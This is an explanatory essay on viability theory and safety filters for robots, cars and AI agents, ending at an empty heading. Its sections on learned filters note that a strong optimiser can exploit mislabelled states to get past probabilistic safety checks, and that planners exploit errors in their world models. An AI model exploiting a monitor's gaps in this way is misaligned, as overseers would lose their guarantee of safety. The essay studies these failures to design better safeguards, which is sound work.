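# Staying within the viable set as a conservatism principle for capable AI agents

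## What it means for a safe continuation to exist

In control theory, a state is viable if at least one course of action from it avoids failure permanently. The set of all viable states is called the viable set, or viability kernel. Builders of robots, cars and aircraft use it to decide how long an automatic safety system can wait before intervening. Some researchers now propose using it for AI agents that use software tools, spend money and act on the open internet. Under this conservative approach, an agent refuses actions that nobody has shown to be safe, which means giving up some useful ones.

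### States, actions and failures

Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field, define a system's state as variables that suffice to characterise the system and predict its behaviour. They count the surroundings as part of the system, so a drone's state includes the position of the trees as well as its own position and speed. An action is anything the controller can set from one moment to the next, within physical limits such as a motor's maximum torque. The dynamics are the rule x′ = f(x, u), which gives the next state x′ from the current state x and the action u. The failure set F contains the states that the designers forbid regardless of any gain in speed or comfort, such as a drone falling out of the sky or a robotic prosthesis forcing a joint past its range of motion.

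A controller that avoids F one step at a time can still end up in it. Kang (2022), in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, gives the example of a drone that has to fly as straight as possible between obstacles. If the drone checks only the next time step, it flies straight on, because nothing is in the way yet, and by the time the tree is one step ahead it can no longer turn. So the definition has to cover the whole future. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, give it in this form:

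V = { x : some controller exists that, starting from x, keeps the system outside F at all times }

A state is viable if at least one course of action from it stays safe forever, even if many others end in disaster. Staying safe forever is a stronger requirement than surviving until the end of some planning horizon.

Viability can be defined one step at a time, so a machine doesn't have to check an infinite future step by step, which would be impossible. If a safe course exists from state x, the rest of that course is still available after its first action, so the next state is viable too. The viable set is therefore the largest set of non-failed states in which every state has at least one action that keeps the system in the set. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) defines it this way. Such an action is called viable, and a controller that always picks a viable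 action never fails.

States are then either failed, viable or unrecoverable. An unrecoverable state is not yet a failure, but nothing the controller does from it can prevent one. Heim and colleagues show all three in a toy model with five states, in which a hovering spaceship can fire its thrusters at two levels or let itself fall. State 5 is the crash, state 4 is unrecoverable, and states 1, 2 and 3 are viable. From state 3, however, only one action avoids the crash, and the ship can never get back to states 1 or 2.

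State 3 shows that viability differs from reversibility and from a comfortable margin of safety, though people easily mistake both for it. An agent can make a change that it can never undo and still be viable, as long as some safe way forward remains. A state with one safe way forward is in the viable set, just like a state with a hundred, so Heim and colleagues add a separate measure, the number (or volume) of viable actions available in each state.

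### The braking car

Take a car that drives straight at a wall. It has speed v and distance d to go, its brakes can slow it by at most b metres per second every second, and it cannot steer. The failure set consists of the states in which the car has hit the wall. At full braking the car stops after v/b seconds and covers v²/(2b) metres on the way, so the state is viable exactly when

v² ≤ 2bd.

At 20 m/s (72 km/h) with b = 5 m/s², the car needs 40 metres to stop. If it is only 30 metres from the wall, it has not crashed yet but can no longer avoid it. Even with the brakes fully on, it hits the wall two seconds later at 10 m/s. At 30 metres, the car is viable only at speeds up to about 17.3 m/s. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, works through the same problem for a robot and plots the boundary of the viable set against position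 and velocity. The boundary is a parabola because stopping from twice the speed takes four times the distance. A robot that is standing still or moving away from the wall is viable at any distance.

The viable set lies between a larger set and a smaller one. The larger is the constraint set, which contains every state that is not currently a failure. The smaller is an invariant set of some fixed policy (a rule that assigns an action to each state). A system that starts in an invariant set and follows the policy never leaves the set. If the car's only policy is to brake gently, at 2 m/s², it needs 100 metres to stop from 20 m/s.

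| Distance to the wall at 20 m/s | No collision now | Full braking stops the car in time (viable) | Gentle braking stops the car in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | yes | no | no |
| 60 m | yes | yes | no |
| 110 m | yes | yes | yes |

At 60 metres the car is viable, but it will crash if it only brakes gently. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) stress in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that this kind of invariance depends on both the system and its controller, so a different controller gives a different set. The viable set, however, depends only on what the car can do.

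Small invariant sets are easy to find. Hsu and colleagues point out that a robot's parked positions form one, since a robot that never moves never hits anything, but such a robot does no useful work. They recall early driverless prototypes that failed to find a safe gap on a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead. The viable set is the largest set that any controller could keep safe, so it limits how much freedom a safety rule can leave an agent.

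Whether a state is viable depends on the model of the dynamics. If rain cuts the best deceleration from 5 to 3 m/s², the car needs 67 metres to stop, so a car at 50 metres that was viable on the dry road is now unrecoverable. Engineers handle this uncertainty by adding a disturbance to the dynamics, which represents wind, worn motors, other people's choices and errors in the model. The robust definition requires the controller to avoid failure under every disturbance within stated bounds. Derajić lets the disturbance depend on the controller's current action but not on future ones, because a controller that is safe against such a disturbance is also safe against one that depends on less information.

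A probabilistic version requires only that the system avoid failure with at least some chosen probability. Hsu and colleagues consider this reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner but less so for a car, because the worst events on the road are so rare that they barely affect a statistical average. When actions have random outcomes and failure must be avoided with certainty, the viable actions are those whose possible outcomes all lie in the viable set. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that no fixed policy starting outside the set avoids failure forever with probability 1.

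The meaning of "viable set" varies in the literature. Heim and colleagues use it for pairs of a state and an action, and use "viability kernel" for the states alone, as do Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*. Each pair contains a viable action, as defined above, and the state in which it is viable, so only the terminology differs.

### The safety filter

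A controller in a viable state can still choose actions that lead to failure. To prevent this, engineers use a safety filter, which checks each action the controller proposes and blocks or replaces any that would take the system out of the viable set. Researchers who train agents by trial and error call this a shield. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, divides the filter into a monitor that evaluates each proposed command and an intervention mechanism that replaces unsafe ones. Hsu and colleagues add a fallback, a policy designed only for safety that the filter holds in reserve.

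Such a filter could check the driver's chosen action once a second. At 70 metres from the wall and 20 m/s, the driver wants to speed up by 2 m/s. One second later the car would be 49 metres from the wall at 22 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes 48.4 metres, so the filter allows the action. At 60 metres and 20 m/s, the same action would leave the car only 39 metres from the wall, so the filter blocks it. The driver can still hold the speed steady there, because the car would then be 40 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, exactly the distance it needs to stop. At 59 metres, holding steady would leave too little room, so the filter has to brake. A simpler filter that checked only for a collision within the next second would allow steady driving at 41 metres, even though one second later the car would be 21 metres from the wall and unable to stop in time.

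This filter is the least restrictive one that still guarantees safety. It can allow any action that leads to a viable state, because a safe continuation still exists and the filter can enforce it later, so refusing now would add no safety. It must refuse any action that leads out of the viable set, because no later refusal will help. Hsu and colleagues state this as a proposition and conclude from it that the best performance a controller can reach behind the perfect filter equals the best that any safe controller could reach without one. Designers can therefore build the task controller without considering safety and build the filter without knowing the task.

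Hsu and colleagues also concede that nobody can compute the perfect filter for most robots of practical interest. Practical filters also block some viable actions, and recent papers measure how many. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three designs by the set of states in which each leaves the controller's action unchanged. A filter with a larger set interferes less often. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) uses ε to quantify the chance that a safe continuation still existed when the filter intervened, with ε = 0 for the least restrictive case.

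The F-16 fighter has carried a filter of this kind since 2014, with a human pilot as the controller. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight over Arizona in May 2016 on which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The automatic system then rolled the wings level, pulled the nose up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. A filter that relies on one manoeuvre protects only the states from which that manoeuvre works, which may not include every viable state. It also intervenes only when it has to, which appeals to people who want capable systems to stay useful.

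### From viability theory to a rule for AI agents

Viability theory dates from 1976 and is mainly the work of the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin, whose 1991 book *Viability Theory* researchers still cite for the definition of the kernel. The theory started from the title of the biologist Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity*. Chance became a system that can evolve in several ways from the same state, with no probabilities attached, and necessity became a list of constraints that must hold at every instant. The basic problem was to find the starting points from which at least one evolution satisfies the constraints forever. Aubin had economies and living things in mind as much as engineering. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011), for instance, applies the kernel to managing ecosystems, where the aim is to keep the whole system in an acceptable condition indefinitely.

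*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) applies the idea to AI systems that interact with people. The state is the AI's internal representation of the situation, such as a chatbot's encoding of the conversation so far. The actions are the AI's next words or the operations it carries out online, and the person takes the place of the disturbance. In the paper's example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot tells the child to take a bowl, nothing has gone wrong yet, but the child may later put a metal bowl in the microwave. A safe reply specifies a microwave-safe bowl from the start.

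Bajcsy and Fisac then prove that the filtered system never enters the failure set if the monitor is accurate and the system starts in a state from which the fallback would stay safe. This holds whatever the AI's ordinary policy proposes and whatever the person does within the assumed bounds. When they wrote, engineers had built safety filters only for physical systems such as vehicles and robots. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) has since described guardrails for generative AI that follow the same design, with a fallback that steers towards a safe outcome where an ordinary guardrail would simply refuse.

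Under the proposed principle, a capable agent should take only viable actions. An action is viable if it leaves the agent at least one way to continue that never enters the failure set. The argument that following this principle would make capable agents both safe and worth having needs five premises.

1. Designers can write the harms that matter as a failure set over things an overseer can observe. For a car this is a matter of detecting collisions. For an AI that talks to people, Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish the true failures, which include financial ruin and psychological harm, from the failures that the AI is in a position to infer, and they impose the constraint on the inferred ones. They list four routes by which people's needs could get into the specification: rules fixed by the designers, common sense drawn from the model's own training, explicit feedback from a user, and inference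 from how that user behaves.

2. Someone, either the agent or its overseer, knows the consequences of actions well enough to tell which states are recoverable. The car needs only the formula for its braking distance. A more open-ended agent needs a world model, that is, a learned model that predicts what follows from an action, together with bounds on what other people might do. Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem takes both as given.

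3. Where nobody can list the harms, familiarity is an adequate substitute. Kang proposes to treat the training data themselves as the constraint and to keep the system, over its whole future course, in regions where those data are dense. The motive is that learned models tend to make errors on inputs unlike anything in their training, and a controller that relies on them may then choose dangerous actions. A rule of this type is a familiarity constraint.

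4. An agent for which a safe continuation exists will take it, or its overseers will make it do so. The definition of viability concerns only what is possible: the car at 45 metres is viable even if the driver is asleep. In Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem the filter supplies the missing step, because every action passes through it before it reaches the world.

5. The actions that remain open are enough for useful work. Bajcsy and Fisac observe that an AI which nobody switches on causes no failures either, so avoiding failure cannot be the whole aim. They want the filter to override the agent as little and as late as possible. How much room that leaves depends on the fallback, since a weak one forces the filter to intervene often and confines the agent to a smaller set of states.

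## How the viable set is computed

Few systems have a formula as simple as the braking car's, so a computer usually has to find the viable set. If the number of states is finite, it can find the set exactly.

### Deleting the doomed states

The algorithm starts with all states outside the failure set. It deletes every state that has no action leading back into the current set, and it repeats this until a pass deletes nothing. With K₀ as the set of non-failed states, each pass computes

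Kₙ₊₁ = { x in Kₙ : some action u has f(x, u) in Kₙ }.

In an example system with six states, the agent can move from A only back to A, from B to A or C, from C to B or D, from D only to F, and from E only to D. F is the failure state, which the agent never leaves. The algorithm starts from {A, B, C, D, E}. The first pass deletes D, whose only move leads to F, but keeps E because D was still in the set when the pass began. The second pass deletes E and the third deletes nothing, so the viable set is {A, B, C}.

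C stays in the viable set even though one of its two moves is fatal. The computation also gives the viable actions in each state. At C, the only one is the move to B. Bouguerra, Fraichard and Fezari (2018), in *Viability-Based Guaranteed Safe Robot Navigation*, call this state-by-state list of viable actions the regulation map, and a safety filter can use it to look up which actions to allow.

The algorithm must stop, because every pass except the last removes at least one state. It never removes a viable state, since such a state always has an action leading to a viable state. When it stops, every remaining state has an action that keeps the system in the set, so all of them are viable. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) includes a computer-checked proof of the general fact behind this argument. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) runs the same procedure on state-action pairs, alternately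 removing pairs that lead outside the set and states with no pairs left.

Stopping after k passes gives a finite-horizon version of the viable set. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* shows that this version contains the states from which the agent can avoid failure for k steps, and that it shrinks towards the viable set as k grows. E is still in it after one pass, so a planner that looks one step ahead from E detects no problem.

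### The safety value function

Designers often want to know how close a state is to the edge of the viable set. For this they need a margin function ℓ(x), which is negative in the failure set and otherwise measures the distance to it. The safety value function is the smallest margin on the way, if the agent behaves as well as possible:

V(x) = max over policies of min over all times t ≥ 0 of ℓ(xₜ).

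For the car heading for the wall, the margin is the distance to the wall, d, and V = d − v²/(2b), where v is the car's speed and b is its deceleration under full braking. At 20 m/s on a dry road, V is 20 at 60 metres, because full braking stops the car 20 metres short of the wall. V is 0 at 40 metres and −10 at 30 metres, where the car would need 10 more metres to stop. The viable set consists of the states with V ≥ 0.

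The closest approach to failure either happens now or lies ahead, which gives an equation linking each state to its successors:

V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }.

This is a Bellman equation. If ℓ takes only the values +1 and −1, applying the equation repeatedly from V = ℓ reproduces the deletion algorithm pass by pass. In continuous time it becomes a Hamilton–Jacobi partial differential equation, and engineers call the method Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), a tutorial, traces the method to the theory of differential games. In such a game, the controller maximizes the smallest margin and the disturbance minimizes it, so the solution gives the robust viable set.

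The equation has a defect that matters for learning. A's only move leads back to A, so the equation there reads V(A) = min{ℓ(A), V(A)}, and every number up to ℓ(A) satisfies it. A learning program that starts with too low a guess will never correct it. Fisac and colleagues solved this in 2019 with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. *λ-Reachability* (2026) restates their equation, which for the best policy and with the signs used here is

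V(x) = (1 − γ) ℓ(x) + γ min{ ℓ(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }.

One can read γ as the probability that the episode continues after each step. Each update multiplies the largest gap between any two guesses by at most γ, so repeated updates bring all guesses to the same solution. As γ approaches 1, that solution approaches the undiscounted value.

The six-state system illustrates the drawback. Suppose the margins are 3 at A, 2 at B and E, 1 at C and D, and −1 at F.

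| State | Margin | Undiscounted value | Value with γ = 0.9 | Value with γ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | −1 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| E | 2 | −1 | −0.52 | 0.68 |
| F | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

With γ = 0.6, E looks safe although it is doomed. This form of discounting always errs in that direction, because it mixes in the present margin, which is never below the smallest margin still to come. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore replaces graded values with a learned yes-or-no label for each state. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) retains a discount but changes the equation so that the value's sign keeps its meaning.

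### Checking one step at a time

A control barrier function lets a controller stay safe without looking ahead at all, provided that somebody has already found such a function. It is a smooth function h that is non-negative exactly on the set to be protected. In addition, every state must offer some action for which

dh/dt ≥ −k·h,

where k is a positive constant. Far from the boundary h may fall quickly, near it only slowly, and on the boundary not at all. A system that starts with h ≥ 0 and always obeys the condition therefore keeps h ≥ 0. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, build the condition into a small optimisation problem that the controller solves as it runs. In its simplest form, the program picks the permitted action closest to the one the task controller wanted.

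For the car, h = d − v²/(2b) works as the barrier function. With b = 5 m/s² and k = 1 per second, a car at 20 m/s may accelerate by up to 5 m/s² when it is 80 metres from the wall. At 60 metres it may not accelerate, at 50 it must brake by at least 2.5 m/s², and at 40 it must brake fully. The barrier makes the car slow down gradually, whereas the least restrictive filter would not intervene until 40 metres and would then brake fully. A larger k brings the behaviour closer to that last-moment braking.

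Finding h is difficult. The plain distance d does not work, because its rate of change is −v however hard the driver brakes at that instant. Massiani and colleagues say that designing a valid barrier function is often as hard as designing an optimal controller, and that engineers typically settle for one that protects a smaller set chosen in advance. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) links the two approaches by deriving barriers from reachability values.

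Even a good barrier depends on what the machine can physically do. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* that the optimisation problem may have no solution when the safety condition conflicts with the limits of the motors or brakes. On a wet road, for example, the condition could require braking at 5 m/s² when the brakes can deliver only 3 m/s². For linear systems, they derive tests that identify regions where a solution always exists.

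### When outcomes are a matter of chance

When actions have random outcomes, *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming* (2010) calculates the highest achievable probability of satisfying the constraints until the end, working backwards from the last step. With no steps left, that probability is 1 in every non-failed state and 0 in every failed state. At each earlier step, the probability in a non-failed state is the average of the next step's probabilities over the outcomes of the best available action. The viable set at confidence level β contains the states where the resulting probability is at least β.

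Suppose the move from C to B has a 1% chance of ending in D instead. From B the agent can go to A and stay there, so the best chance of survival from C is 99%. C therefore belongs to the viable set at the 95% level, but not if the designers require certainty.

The length of the horizon matters a great deal. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023) defines probabilistic safety as the chance of staying in the safe set for the next H steps. An agent that runs a 1% risk of leaving the set at every step has about a 90% chance of staying in it for ten steps and about a 37% chance for a hundred, and this chance approaches zero as the horizon grows.

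### Errors in two directions

Any approximation of the viable set will misclassify some states. If a program wrongly deletes A from the six-state system, the agent can still move between B and C forever, so it stays safe and loses only the use of A. If the program wrongly keeps D, the filter permits the move from C to D, and the next state is F. A set that is too small therefore limits the agent unnecessarily, but wrongly including even one state can void the safety guarantee.

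Saint-Pierre's algorithm, the standard method for continuous systems, can make the dangerous error of counting non-viable states as viable. It lays a grid over the states and deletes grid points as above. Because moves rarely end exactly on a grid point, it counts a move as successful if it ends near a surviving one. This rounding could treat a car 38 metres from the wall at 20 m/s as if it were 40 metres away, where it can just stop, when it would actually hit the wall at about 4.5 m/s. Bouguerra and colleagues list a further error, in which the system passes through a forbidden state between two time steps. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) notes that the share of wrongly included points falls as the grid gets finer.

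Bouguerra and colleagues adapted the algorithm to err on the safe side, leaving out viable states rather than including unviable ones. Their version needs more computation than methods that test a few chosen escape manoeuvres. In seven simulated scenarios that combined constraints on collisions, visibility and speed, a simple robot using the resulting sets never violated a constraint. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) offers a method that errs on the safe side at any grid resolution.

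Deletion starts with too large a set and shrinks it toward the viable set, so its intermediate results are unsafe to use. *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) describes the same convergence from above for Hamilton–Jacobi methods that start from an overestimate. By contrast, a set in which the agent can demonstrably stay, such as the car's states under gentle braking, is safe to use immediately, even if it is small.

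Shrinking the viable set by hand doesn't reliably produce a set that the system can stay inside. At 20 m/s, a rule that the car must stay at least 100 metres from the wall allows only viable states. But a car exactly 100 metres from the wall and heading towards it at 20 m/s will break the rule a moment later whatever it does, so a filter enforcing the rule would have no action left to permit.

### Beyond grids

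A grid over the car's distance and speed, with 100 points for each variable, has 10,000 cells. With six variables it has 10¹² cells, and storing one four-byte number for each takes four terabytes. A drone has twelve variables for its position, orientation and their rates of change, so its grid has 10²⁴ cells. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) puts the practical limit of grid methods at about five variables.

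Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate the value function, either by fitting the Hamilton–Jacobi equation, as the program DeepReach does, or by reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves through trial and error. The learned function may contain errors, so *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) corrects it with a statistical test. The user picks a tolerated violation rate ε and a confidence level, and the test yields a bound δ on the network's error. The filter treats a state as safe only if its learned value exceeds δ. At the chosen confidence, the probability that such a state is unsafe is at most ε.

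*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) notes that probabilistic checks of this sort do not necessarily cover the worst case. This seriously limits their use for a filter on a strong optimiser, because a task controller that gains by entering mislabelled states will enter them more often than random test runs do. Deterministic checks cover the worst case, but they must track whole sets of states through the network's nonlinearities, which is hard.

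#### Penalties for failure

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a discounted sum of rewards, and practitioners commonly subtract a large penalty for failure without a guarantee that it will work. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty does ensure safety if failure follows every unrecoverable state within some fixed time T. Any penalty above a finite threshold then makes every optimal policy safe, and also optimal among the safe policies for the original task.

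The proof shows that a large enough penalty p makes every action that leaves the viable set worse than staying in it. Inside the set, a safe policy never incurs the penalty, so the best safe return doesn't depend on p. Outside it, every policy incurs the penalty, and discounting reduces it to no less than p·γᵀ.

The threshold grows exponentially with T. In one example, a robot on a shelf loses one unit of reward per second until it reaches the far end, but gains one per second while falling off the edge. With the settings in the paper's plots, a one-second fall requires a penalty of about 4.4, and a five-second fall requires about 295. Penalising an earlier state on the path to failure makes the problem easier.

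The threshold also depends on the rewards. In a simplified satellite model, failure means crashing or drifting out of radio range. If the only reward is for reaching the target orbit at rest, any positive failure penalty is enough. Rewarding the right altitude at any speed raises the required failure penalty to 111, because the satellite can then collect reward in states where it is bound to fail. Penalizing high speed and thrust raises it to 136.

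The result holds only for zero risk. Massiani and colleagues give a two-action example in which the best policy within the risk limit takes the dangerous action 10% of the time. Only one penalty makes this policy optimal, and under that penalty every other frequency, including 100%, is equally good. The proof also fails for neural networks, where changing the value of one state also changes the values of others.

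#### Keeping viable actions open

A safe policy can still run along the edge of the viable set. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) studies entropy regularisation as a remedy, which many learning algorithms already use. It adds a reward for randomness in the agent's choices, weighted by a parameter called the temperature. A safe policy can randomise only over viable actions, so its entropy in a state is at most the logarithm of the number of viable actions there. Heim and colleagues proposed this number as a safety measure. The agent therefore tends to avoid states with few viable actions, and to a lesser degree the states that lead to them.

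In a grid world with a cliff, higher temperatures moved the agent's preferred path away from the edge. In a second experiment, the reward encouraged the agent to tilt a pendulum towards 40°, an angle the motor was too weak to hold. Agents trained at higher temperatures kept the pendulum closer to upright and withstood stronger random disturbances. A simulated hopping robot also became more robust, but it hopped more slowly, and some training runs produced a robot that stood still.

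The link between entropy and robustness is an experimental finding, and the paper leaves a formal account to later work. The paper does prove that a large enough penalty makes the policy's most probable action safe. But the randomised policy always has some chance of taking an unsafe action, and a high enough temperature outweighs any fixed penalty.

#### One value function for task and safety

A separate filter has a practical drawback: if the task policy keeps pushing towards the boundary, the filter keeps overriding it, which makes the motion jerky. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, learn the task and the constraint together. Leaving out disturbances and randomness, their equation for the value of action u in state x is

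Q(x, u) = (1 − γ) min{ r, ℓ } + γ min{ r + max over u′ of Q(x′, u′), S(x, u) }.

Here r is the task reward, x′ is the next state, and S is the safety value of the policy that the agent is currently learning. S caps the expected reward, so any amount above S is ignored. A small change in Q can change the preferred action and shift S abruptly, so the algorithm updates S faster than Q.

Rao and colleagues prove that, for finite systems and under assumptions about the learning process, their method converges to the highest return any policy can earn without leaving the viable set. Older methods that learn both together limit violations only on average. The proof requires the designers to multiply the margin ℓ by a large factor so that the ceiling doesn't reduce the rewards of safe behaviour. This factor grows without limit as the margin kept by the tightest safe policy approaches zero.

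A neural version of the method was tested on eleven simulated control tasks, with an adversary disturbing the agent and 1,500 test runs per task. The highest average violation cost on any task was 0.03. The method earned more reward than a least restrictive safety filter on ten of the eleven tasks. On one hopping task, it scored 3,267 and the filter scored 1,170, but the method had a few violations and the filter had none.

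Hsu and colleagues' proposition that a filter does not reduce performance holds only for a perfect filter, and the filter in these tests was learned. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks break the strict guarantee. Their method also requires a well-defined margin and full knowledge of the state.

### Reachability inside a world model

For many failures, nobody can write down the margin or the dynamics. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, use the example of a robot arm that must not spill an open bag of sweets. They train a world model that compresses camera images into a latent state and predicts how actions change it. People label whether each image shows a failure, and a classifier trained on these labels supplies the margin. Reinforcement learning then solves the discounted safety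 equation on trajectories that the world model simulates.

The first test of the method used a simulated car that steers around an obstacle, a problem where the correct answer can be computed on a grid. The image-based filter misclassified 0.3% of states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. For a learned filter with access to the true state, these error rates were 1.1% and 0.8%. From 250 viable starting points, the image-based safety policy avoided the obstacle 240 times and the policy with the true state 246 times. When the training data contained no right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if the car could avoid the obstacle only by turning right.

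In a second simulation, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. In one recorded failure, the value function marked the state as doomed at step 14, and the blocks had fallen by step 28. The experiment used 50 runs to compare the method with SQRL, a rival that estimates the risk of failure and blocks actions above a chosen risk threshold.

| Method | Success without toppling | Blocks toppled | Task not completed |
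|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The filter nearly halved the failures without stopping the robot from working, but one run in five still failed.

For the real bag of sweets, the training data consisted of 1,000 sequences of random actions, 150 careful lifts and 150 spills. A deliberately poor policy spilled in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it, and in 3 of those 4 it lost a single sweet. The filter didn't hinder a good policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without it.

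The same filter worked on bags of other colours and on a different tabletop, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder recognised the new bags as similar, while the world model mispredicted how they would move. *When World Models Lie* (2026) responds to such errors by making the filter more cautious whenever the model's recent predictions have been wrong. A latent state can also omit information needed to judge safety. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) notes that if a safe state and an unsafe state have the same latent state, a filter must treat them alike.

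Nakamura and colleagues had to compute a new value function for each new constraint. *AnySafe* (2025) removes that step by training on many possible constraints, so a user can specify a failure with an image while the robot is running. Nakamura and colleagues claim no formal guarantee, since the world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong. Even a perfect solution would protect the robot only from outcomes its world model can predict, so the training data had to include spills.

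## Using familiarity with past data as the constraint

Learned models, such as the one that predicted the spills, tend to make errors on inputs unlike their training data. A planner makes this problem worse because it compares many possible actions and picks the one with the best predicted result, so it tends to pick actions whose results the model overrates. Engineers call this model exploitation, and a familiarity constraint guards against it. Kang points out that model exploitation is a second reason for caution with a learned controller, besides physical dangers such as falling over or hitting an obstacle.

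### Three measures of familiarity

The most direct measure of familiarity is data density, written P(x, u), which is the share of the training data at or near state x and action u. A neural network called a density model can estimate it.

Disagreement among models is an indirect measure of familiarity with past data. Engineers train several models on the same data, starting each from different random settings, and compare their predictions. The models end up agreeing where data are plentiful and fill the gaps differently where data are sparse. *Biased Dreams* (2026) notes that researchers typically treat agreement within such a group, called an ensemble, as evidence that the predictions match the real environment.

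Closeness to a trusted policy is the probability that a trusted driver or demonstrator would choose action u in state x.

These measures can conflict. If one recording in a thousand shows an icy road, a learner who brakes there as the instructor did stays close to the trusted policy, although the data are sparse. Disagreement between models can also be low where there are no data. Five models trained only on dry roads will all predict that a car at 20 m/s can stop within 40 metres. They will predict the same in the rain if nothing in their input shows that the road is wet, although the car then needs 67 metres.

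### The Lyapunov density model

A filter that checks familiarity one step at a time has the same weakness as the drone that looks only one step ahead. The next state may be familiar and still lead only to unfamiliar ones. Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, solve this problem for data density. Their Lyapunov density model (LDM) is a continuous function G(x, u) that meets two conditions:

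1. For every state x and action u, there is a next action u′ with G(f(x, u), u′) ≤ G(x, u).
2. For every x and u, G(x, u) ≥ −log P(x, u).

−log P is large where data are rare, so it measures how unfamiliar a situation is. Condition 2 means that G is at least as large as this measure for the present situation. Condition 1 means that the agent can always continue without raising G.

Together, the two conditions guarantee that the agent can stay in any level set of G (all the pairs with G at or below a given value) without the density falling below a corresponding threshold c. Suppose the agent takes an action with G ≤ −log c. By condition 1, it then has a next action with G ≤ −log c, another after that, and so on forever. By condition 2, the density is at least c at every one of these steps. The name comes from Lyapunov functions, which control engineers use like a measure of energy to show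 that a system can stay close to a resting point.

Many functions meet both conditions. The one that restricts the agent least is

G(x₀, u₀) = min over u₁, u₂, … of max over t ≥ 0 of −log P(xₜ, uₜ).

G is the value of −log P at the least familiar moment of the agent's future course, when that course is chosen to make this moment as familiar as possible. Kang and colleagues prove that, if G is continuous, each of its level sets is the largest set in which the agent can keep the density at or above a chosen level c. If the safety value function uses log P − log c as its margin, the safety value equals −G − log c. The LDM therefore computes the viable set that results from counting every situation with density below c as a failure, and the same G works for every choice of c.

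To compute G, Kang and colleagues start from −log P and repeatedly apply the backup operator

TG(x, u) = max{ −log P(x, u), min over u′ of γ·G(f(x, u), u′) }.

With γ = 1, each pass extends the lookahead by one step, and the results converge to the closed form above wherever it is finite. A discount γ below 1 makes the error analysis easier but weakens the guarantee for distant steps. With γ = 0.9 and a threshold of .05, even a perfectly fitted G guarantees only that the density ten steps later is at least about .0002.

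The six-state system shows how an LDM differs from a one-step check. C leads to B or D, E leads only to D, and D leads only to the failure state F. Suppose the training data have the densities in the table and the designers set the threshold at .05. Kang and colleagues assign a density to each state-action pair, but this example uses one density per state for simplicity. The table converts G back into densities, so an LDM score is the lowest density on the best path.

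| State | Density | LDM score after one pass | Final LDM score | One-step density check | LDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .40 | .40 | .40 | admits | admits |
| B | .25 | .25 | .25 | admits | admits |
| C | .20 | .20 | .20 | admits | admits |
| D | .10 | .001 | .001 | admits | refuses |
| E | .049 | .049 | .001 | refuses | refuses |
| F | .001 | .001 | .001 | refuses | refuses |

The one-step check lets the agent move from C to D because D's density is twice the threshold. The next state after D is F. The LDM score for D is .001, which rules out the move. The score for D falls in the first pass and the score for E falls in the second, the same order in which the deletion algorithm removed them.

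The LDM admits A, B and C, which is exactly the viable set, but only because F is the rarest state in the data. The calculation includes no measure of harm, so it would also admit D if the data contained many visits to F. The theorem guarantees that the agent can stay in familiar situations, but whether those are safe depends on the data. Kang and colleagues add that familiarity does not guarantee accurate predictions either.

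How much freedom the constraint leaves the agent also depends on how the data was collected. Kang and colleagues computed G for a system that spirals away from its resting point unless a controller holds it back. In one data set, the actions were random and mostly too close to zero to stop the spiral, so the agent could stay at high density only in a very small region around the resting point. In another, a noisy controller had stabilised the system, and the agent could stay in most of the dense region.

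#### Why a longer plan is not enough

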